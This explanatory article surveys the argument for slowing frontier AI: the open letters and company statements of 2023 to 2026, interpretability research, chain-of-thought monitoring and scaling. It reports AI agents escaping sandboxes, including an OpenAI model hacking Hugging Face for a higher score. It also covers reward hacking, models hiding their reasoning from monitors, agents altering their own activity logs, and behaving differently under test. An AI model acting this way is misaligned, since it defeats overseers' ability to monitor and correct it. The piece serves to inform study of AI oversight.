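# Loss of control as a reason to slow frontier AI development

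## What is the argument for slowing down, and who has made it?

Some AI researchers give loss of control as their main reason for slowing the development of frontier AI, and since September 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI companies have done the same. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, do most of the work of building them. The argument is that these companies are building the systems faster than anyone can learn to understand, predict and control them, and that they should slow down together until they share safety rules that outsiders can check.

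The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The developers carried on, but in 2026 their employees, chief scientists and finally chief executives made versions of the same argument, though they disagree about what follows from it. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. Its strongest form is a pause, a temporary stop to some defined kind of development, and most of the insiders who spoke up in 2026 wanted something weaker.

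### Training, agents and alignment

Engineers train a frontier system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict the next piece of a text. An automatic procedure then shifts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Jakub Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the product in his essay *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed". Many current models also produce written reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and researchers monitor it for signs of trouble.

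An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using tools such as a computer or a browser. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have changed a file or sent a message. Agents can also now work for much longer. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's best model in March 2024 could manage software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later the figure was 12 hours. Both figures are for tasks at which a model succeeds half the time.

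Almost everything that supporters of a slowdown wrote in the second half of 2026 mentions one incident with AI agents. In July, OpenAI was running an evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or how it tends to behave. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, OpenAI's most advanced model broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a higher score. Nobody had asked for the attack.

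Researchers would call this a failure of alignment, the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers and users intend, including in situations outside its training. Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflicting, or its surroundings are new. The Hugging Face agents show how uneven the results of training can be. By Pachocki's account, they respected one boundary by not trying to trick people, but they crossed others, even though doing so was just as plainly against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

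Poor alignment would matter less if people could always catch it. Oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it in time.

### What loss of control means

Loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it. A breach that people can contain is an accident, perhaps a serious one, but not loss of control. The Hugging Face incident ended with nobody hurt and little economic damage, so it does not meet this definition. Those who cite it treat it as a warning about what more capable agents might do.

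Humans could lose control of AI suddenly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a swarm of agents that is more capable than the ones at OpenAI but no better aligned. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. The timeframe and the sum are his own estimates.

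People could also lose control gradually, without any single event they would recognise as the moment it happened. Favaro and Clark sketch a path in which the rare misalignment of today's models becomes more frequent and less well understood as those models build their successors, until people lose control. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it. At Anthropic, the company's own AI system, Claude, now writes most of the code. Human review has already become a bottleneck, and the obvious remedy is to hand more of it to software.

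Loss of control can be accidental, when developers try to build a safe system and fail, or deliberate, when somebody trains or instructs an agent to do harm and releases it. Pachocki expects the boundary to blur, because a very capable agent trained for malicious work is likely to go beyond what its operator intended. The distinction still matters for policy, because a slowdown gives careful developers time to avoid accidents but does much less about a malicious operator using an existing system. It could also delay defensive tools. Pachocki calls the need for such tools the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, although he adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

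### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for slowing down looks like this:

1. Developers do not fully understand, predict or control the systems they train.
2. The capabilities of those systems are growing faster than the means of controlling them.
3. If AI systems come to design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, the gap will widen.
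4. Competition stops each developer from waiting on its own.
5. Developers therefore need a coordinated slowdown, to last until they have shared safety protocols: rules for developing advanced AI that several developers follow and outsiders can check.

Evidence can count for or against each of the four premises. The conclusion also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which evidence alone cannot decide.

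The least controversial premise is that developers do not fully understand their systems. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are fundamentally experiments, that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them, and that the results become harder to interpret as the systems improve. But the word "fully" makes the premise easy to accept, since doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand. The argument needs the stronger premise that developers understand their systems too little for what is at stake, which already involves some judgement about acceptable risk.

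The claim that capability is advancing faster than control is hard to verify because researchers can time the tasks that an agent completes but have no similar scale for control. Pachocki's evidence is mixed. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought. He concludes that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general intelligence.

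Recursive self-improvement has not happened yet, so any claim about its effect on the gap is a forecast. Favaro and Clark consider three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people still choose the direction, or AI fully builds its own successors. They think the evidence points towards the second. They are least certain about how the alignment problem would be solved, or fail to be solved, under full self-improvement, and they allow that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed. So even a company that asks for the option to slow down claims only that self-improvement might make control worse, and that the mistake could be irreversible.

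Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the premise about competition in July 2026, arguing that the companies belong to the people asking for help, who could just stop. Pachocki partly accepts this, since he promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling where necessary. A weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that a developer can wait but achieves little by waiting alone. According to Anthropic, one laboratory could pause immediately, but the main effect would be to change who is in front.

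Even if all four premises hold, they do not establish that development should slow down. Developers would have to use the time well, which is uncertain because, as Pachocki points out, concrete advances in alignment have so far been closely tied to advances in AI generally. The slowdown must also not give the lead to someone less careful. Beyond these questions of fact, people can disagree about how safe is safe enough. The organisers of the 2023 letter wanted systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Amodei holds that risks can never fall to zero but that good choices can make them very small. He also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. On that view, people will die in every year of delay whom AI could have saved, so two people who agreed on every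 fact about AI systems could still disagree about slowing down.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations. It describes a race to build ever more powerful systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It includes most of the premises above, but not self-improvement, which dominates the 2026 calls for a slowdown.

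The organisers asked all AI laboratories to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. They said explicitly that they wanted a step back from the race to ever larger and less predictable models, not a halt to AI development in general.

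During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to develop shared safety protocols, which independent outside experts would audit and oversee. The organisers also wanted developers and policymakers to build public institutions: AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, an auditing and certification system, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. They cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as technologies that societies had held back before.

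By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Development did not pause, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records, and today's systems are far more capable than the first version of GPT-4. The organisers did report some political effects, including that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. In May 2023 researchers and public figures signed a different statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but made no request about the pace of development.

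Critics objected to the letter within days, and the organisers replied on 31 March in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). To the charge that the letter fed hype about AI, they replied that they knew of no natural barrier to systems that match people at almost any task. They accepted that they might be wrong, but said the consequences if they were right were too large to ignore. This objection has held up worse than any of the others, because AI systems breaking into other companies' computers by themselves, a speculative idea in 2023, had been reported in the news by the summer of 2026.

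Other critics thought that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers. The organisers said that they took those harms seriously and had supported laws against them, including the European Union's AI Act. This answers the accusation of indifference but not quite the worry about attention, since coverage of a campaign that leads with loss of control will tend to focus on that risk.

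Two of the replies are hard to reconcile. When asked what six months could achieve if nobody could even define "more powerful than GPT-4", the Future of Life Institute proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for power, and conceded that the wider work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". When asked whether other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that. Each answer is plausible, but a pause long enough for the work would have been longer than the one the organisers defended as harmless, and they did not say how rivals would behave during it. News of the letter also spread before its planned release, and people added false names to it before the organisers tightened their checks.

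Amodei has since raised a different objection, writing that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In his account, the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models, by contrast, can teach researchers a great deal about what can go wrong. This objection seems strong for laboratory research but weaker against the rest of the letter, because regulators, auditors and ways of verifying an agreement take years to build and do not depend on having a dangerous model to study, so three more years would have helped. Favaro and Clark, writing for Amodei's company, observe that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to set up and add that "we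 don't have that long".

In interviews and questionnaires, 37 of the expert signatories explained why they had signed, and most supported the letter's spirit more than its text. Many neither expected a pause nor argued for one, and many did not have existential risk as their main concern. All of them thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI inappropriately fast, and that this could be very dangerous. Some had signed to give developers who wanted to be careful an excuse to slow down. Others hoped to hurry regulators along, or to give the public a more accurate picture of the technology. They worried about convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies, and they differed widely on how much regulation would be wise. Thirty-seven people are a small sample, but it would be a mistake to read the 27,565 signatures as votes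 for a six-month pause, and the same caution applies to the longer lists of names that came later.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

The next large campaign began on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released a statement asking for a ban, with no fixed term, on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 prominent signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right.

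In 2026 the initiative shifted to the AI companies and their employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, gave internal data on how much of its own development work the company had handed to AI, and included a passage in favour of being able to slow down. "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement by employees of the leading developers, followed on 28 July. A copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. Named signatories included Amodei and his fellow Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI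 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to agree on a pace among themselves, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Pachocki's essay followed on the 6th. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race towards self-improving models, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. The same week, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at more than 10%, according to a headline in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody has a method for measuring such a probability, so the figure is best read as one informed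 person's degree of worry. Amodei published his essay on the 12th and followed it in November with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

These documents are easy to lump together as calls for a slowdown. Their requests differ a good deal.

| Date | Who | Request | Conditions and limits | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute and signatories, as quoted by the Center for AI Safety | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | To stay until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it | Stop now, for one kind of system |
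| 4 June 2026 | Favaro and Clark for Anthropic | The world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" | Several leading developers, in several countries, stop on the same terms, and each can verify that the others have stopped | Build the means to slow later |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier developers, as quoted by The Next Web | Washington should support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development | No pause or slowdown at present | Build the means to slow later |
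| 4 September 2026 | State lawmakers, on the site of the New York State Assembly | Developers should immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework | To work together until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability | Slow now |
| 6 September 2026 | Pachocki | Voluntary slowdowns should become commonplace; governments should make international coordination a top priority | Until "shared safety bars are established" | Slow now |
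| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Developers "must slow the pace" of capability gains, through resident outside evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then global coordination | No halt to training or technical progress; some coordination needs government support | Slow now |
| November 2026 | Amodei | A law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and audits, resident evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing | Rejects stopping or pausing | Slow now, by law |

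Stopping now means accepting all the drawbacks of a halt at once. The superintelligence statement is stricter than the 2023 letter because it has no end date and its conditions might never be met, but milder because it forbids a future kind of system and leaves present ones alone. It is also the only one of these calls that makes public consent a formal condition for going ahead. Its main weakness is that developers reach more capable systems in small steps, so the ban needs a rule for deciding which step goes too far.

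Building the means to slow down later is a much smaller commitment than slowing down now, which probably explains why so many executives could sign "Pacing the Frontier". Even a signatory who thinks today's pace is fine can support it. OpenAI endorsed it in those terms, saying the need to pace may arise "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request matters because a verified slowdown is impossible without the tools to verify it, but it binds nobody. Anthropic made a similar promise in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but no system existed for them to prove it.

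The Next Web collected the main objections to the July statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Others suspected the large companies of trying to keep out newer competitors. Every safety letter from an established firm faces this charge, and nobody has proved it in this case. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

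In September, Pachocki and Amodei went further and called for the pace to change now. Pachocki argues that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Amodei gives two reasons. The first is AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which he thinks every frontier company should treat as its own. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

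Amodei defines pacing loosely, as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirming that they have. He expects progress to "still seem fast". The only step he immediately committed Anthropic to was giving evaluators lasting access like an employee's. He calls this access the key to verifying any promise about pace, which is reasonable, but access alone does not slow development.

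Amodei's competitors replied quickly and, for the most part, briefly. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reported that Altman agreed, wrote that the subject had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Of the three, only Altman made a concrete commitment, and none named a model he would delay or a rate of progress he would not exceed.

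President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the danger is real but objects to the people who propose to manage it. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. His objection is to who sets the pace rather than to the argument's premises, and it applies most strongly to the voluntary schemes.

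Amodei's November essay partly meets that objection by asking for legislation, but it also narrows what he will support. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei's position is also hard to reconcile with an Anthropic article from five months earlier, in which Favaro and Clark wanted the world to be able to pause and expected the company to join in if its rivals verifiably did.

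## Why can developers not fully understand or predict the systems they train?

Developers can look up every number inside a frontier model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer or predict what it will do in a situation they have not tried. Both problems start with how they train it.

### What developers choose and what training produces

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using adjustable numbers called parameters. The result is a probability for every token that could come next.

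At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives the next token, "Paris", a probability of 5%. The training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 3.0. It then uses calculus to work out, for all the parameters at once, whether a slight increase in each would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Afterwards the model might give "Paris" 6%, for a loss of about 2.8. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens.

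Developers choose the layout of the layers, the data, the loss, the number of parameters and the size of each adjustment, but not the parameters' values or the mechanism by which the finished model arrives at its answers. The loss depends only on the model's predictions, so any mechanism that predicts well can achieve a low loss. A model could learn to multiply by memorising a table, finding a general method, or combining the two in a way nobody has thought of. All of these could have the same loss on the problems in the training data but give different answers to other problems.

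Reinforcement learning also doesn't fully determine what a model learns. If automatic tests decide the score for a programming task, a program that works and a program that tricks the tests get the same reward. Pachocki describes two ways developers can try to reward good conduct as well. They can have another AI system judge the model's actions against written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covered. Or they can select and write training text that gives the model broadly decent habits of thought, but enough later training on very hard goals can teach the model to adapt those decent-sounding thoughts to serve the goal. In both cases, developers know what they rewarded but not exactly what the model learned.

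Researchers call the step from training cases to new ones generalisation. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it and probably will not get one soon without help from more powerful AI. An engineer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and change that line. If the fault is in a model, the engineer can train the model further and check whether the fault has gone, but that check does not show what else the extra training changed.

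### What interpretability researchers can read

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Researchers in the field have a large advantage over neuroscientists, since they can record every unit in the network at once, switch any of them off and repeat the experiment exactly. Even so, the front page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, still says of such networks that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

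The obvious unit to study is the neuron, a small component of a layer that produces one number, its activation, which is strong for some inputs and weak for others. Many neurons do not respond to just one recognisable thing, as researchers had hoped they would. One neuron in an early image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore began training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a longer list of simpler features, but this meant they were studying an approximation of the original model.

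In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons. In January Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, meaning that comparatively few neurons matter at a time. In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its own classic examples and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

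Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, in which he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these have one main function, roughly another 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures from 2023 were much lower. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

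Cammarata thinks that much of what looked like arbitrary packing comes from how neurons grow during training. He describes one that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron would take these for unrelated patterns. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion he has since published with Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that researchers can predict when they will fire.

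Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as a single thing, and he offers it as a rough indication rather than a measurement. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests that researchers use to decide whether a unit has one meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, a short description fits it, it has one causal role, or nobody can split it further. A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

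Anthropic returned to studying individual neurons in November with *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). The paper is better support for Cammarata than a repeat of his audit would have been, because it used a different method. It examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open model from Meta fires on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

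### Why readable parts do not yet explain the whole

Even if Cammarata is right about the parts, there are a great many of them, and the number that matters grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by a group under the name inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to predict almost as well as they did with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Gemma is the extreme case, and in another family the number rose by only 40%, but it increased with size in all four families of conventional design.

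Cammarata estimates that 2% to 4% of the neurons in Qwen are unexplained. If the same were true of the largest Gemma, about 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained contributions would go into a single token. This estimate is rough because it combines two measures from two different models. Most of those contributions are probably unimportant, but an auditor who wants to rule something out cannot assume so.

Understanding how neurons work together is harder than labelling them individually. A label describes what a neuron does on the text researchers have tried, but a model's behaviour depends on how thousands of neurons act together, which changes with every input. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. If even a simple fact is spread across many neurons, a tendency such as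 being honest under pressure is unlikely to be located in one place where someone could check it.

Interpretability is already useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training. Perhaps most usefully, the paper found that methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge mostly appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Somebody who only asked the model questions might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Auditors can therefore find particular problems and test particular claims, but nobody can yet certify that a network contains no other problems.

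### Reading the chain of thought

Developers have relied more on the chain of thought, which is written in ordinary language. In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had one AI system read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reading the reasoning could catch far more of this than watching only actions and outputs, and a weaker model, GPT-4o, could do the reading. That is encouraging, because people will often want to check a new system with an older one they trust more.

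*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought works, and describes this as luck. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before it must produce a token, so for a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models also had trouble keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to. OpenAI thought this second limitation valuable enough to publish *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

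OpenAI tries to score only a model's results and not train on its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning. If developers penalised a model whenever its reasoning contained a plan to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down, and training would reward both equally. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says it did so mainly to protect the reasoning from such pressure in the long run, and secondarily to keep competitors from copying the model. He also notes that reading the chain of thought cannot reveal a bad tendency that needs no written reasoning.

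Researchers from several competing laboratories already described the opportunity as fragile in July 2025, in the subtitle of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025). Pachocki gives three reasons why it has become less reliable since:

- Reasoning now mixes with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so training pressure reaches text that they meant to leave alone.
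- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Models have become much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has since measured the last two. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the findings, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), covers them in more detail. AISI rated mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. Without writing out their working, earlier models could solve problems rated at about six minutes at most, while GPT-6 Astra solved one rated at about 40. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands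 of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not measure how often a model would do this unasked.

OpenAI has looked for the causes in training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that better basic text prediction and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper calls its measures of these abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. If so, this is partly a side effect of making models better and can happen without any developer intending it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often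 than earlier models do. The article also mentions a report, which OpenAI disputes, that a new technique for improving performance had made the model's thoughts less transparent.

A monitor can also look only at a model's actions, but this is a weaker safeguard. In another AISI experiment, a monitor saw the actions but not the reasoning of models that were trying to leave a simulated sandbox. In the least protected setup, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

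AISI still finds chain-of-thought monitoring valuable where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their reasoning about it remained readable. Pachocki hopes to combine the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's internal activity directly. But chain-of-thought monitoring, the method developers rely on most, is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

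### What scaling laws predict

Developers might manage without understanding a mechanism if they could predict what it would do. They can predict one thing about a training run rather well, which is its loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now of Anthropic, and his colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow:

L ∝ N^(−a)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and a is a constant, estimated at 0.076 for models with enough data and training time. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a fall of about 16%. A hundred times the parameters cuts it by about 30%. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind revised the guidance on scaling, finding that developers should increase the data in proportion to the parameters, but loss still fell predictably as models grew.

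But the loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any ability that people worry about. A fall of 16% could come from better grammar, more facts, better arithmetic or a little of each. A skill that matters for one token in a million could appear with hardly any effect on the average. OpenAI's November study found that models with a lower loss reason better without written steps. That finding gives the direction of the change, but no one could have used it to predict a jump from six-minute problems to 40-minute ones. The 2020 law also describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of what a current agent can do comes from reinforcement learning afterwards.

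In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a problem takes 20 steps and errors in each step are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right about 1% of the time (0.8^20). At 90% per step the figure is 12%, and at 95% it is 36%. Scoring only complete answers can therefore make steady improvement on the individual steps look like a sudden jump.

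This is a convincing account of many of those early graphs, but it is less reassuring about safety. If an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, the defenders care whether the attacker completes all 20, and that chance really does rise from 1% to 36%. Predicting the rise would require knowing in advance which steps the attack needs and measuring a model's success at each. The argument also covers only what models can do, not what they tend to do, such as whether they would attack at all. The dispute is several years old, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still lists as a limitation that relevant "capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

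### How forecasts of progress have fared

People also forecast AI progress by judgement and by extending trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

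In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He was right that the main drivers of progress would keep working, but he acknowledges that his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low. He still rates his forecasts as better than most.

Some forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes AI systems automating programming and then quickly surpassing people. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed they had described. They later raised this estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. Progress was still much closer to their scenario, which was among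 the fastest that anyone took seriously, than most superforecasters would have guessed.

The forecasters have mostly been too cautious, though their next error could go the other way. For the case for slowing down, the size of the errors matters more than their direction. A developer who plans to have a safeguard ready before a certain ability arrives needs to estimate when that will be, and even careful people have been badly wrong over periods as short as 18 months. These forecasts also concern measurable progress, which anyone can check afterwards, whereas nobody has a comparable record of predicting how a new model will behave.

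### When a model suspects a test

Developers have no theory that predicts how a model will behave, so they rely on evaluations and assume that the model will act in much the same way after release. This assumption is weaker if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, because it may then behave well only when it recognises a test.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

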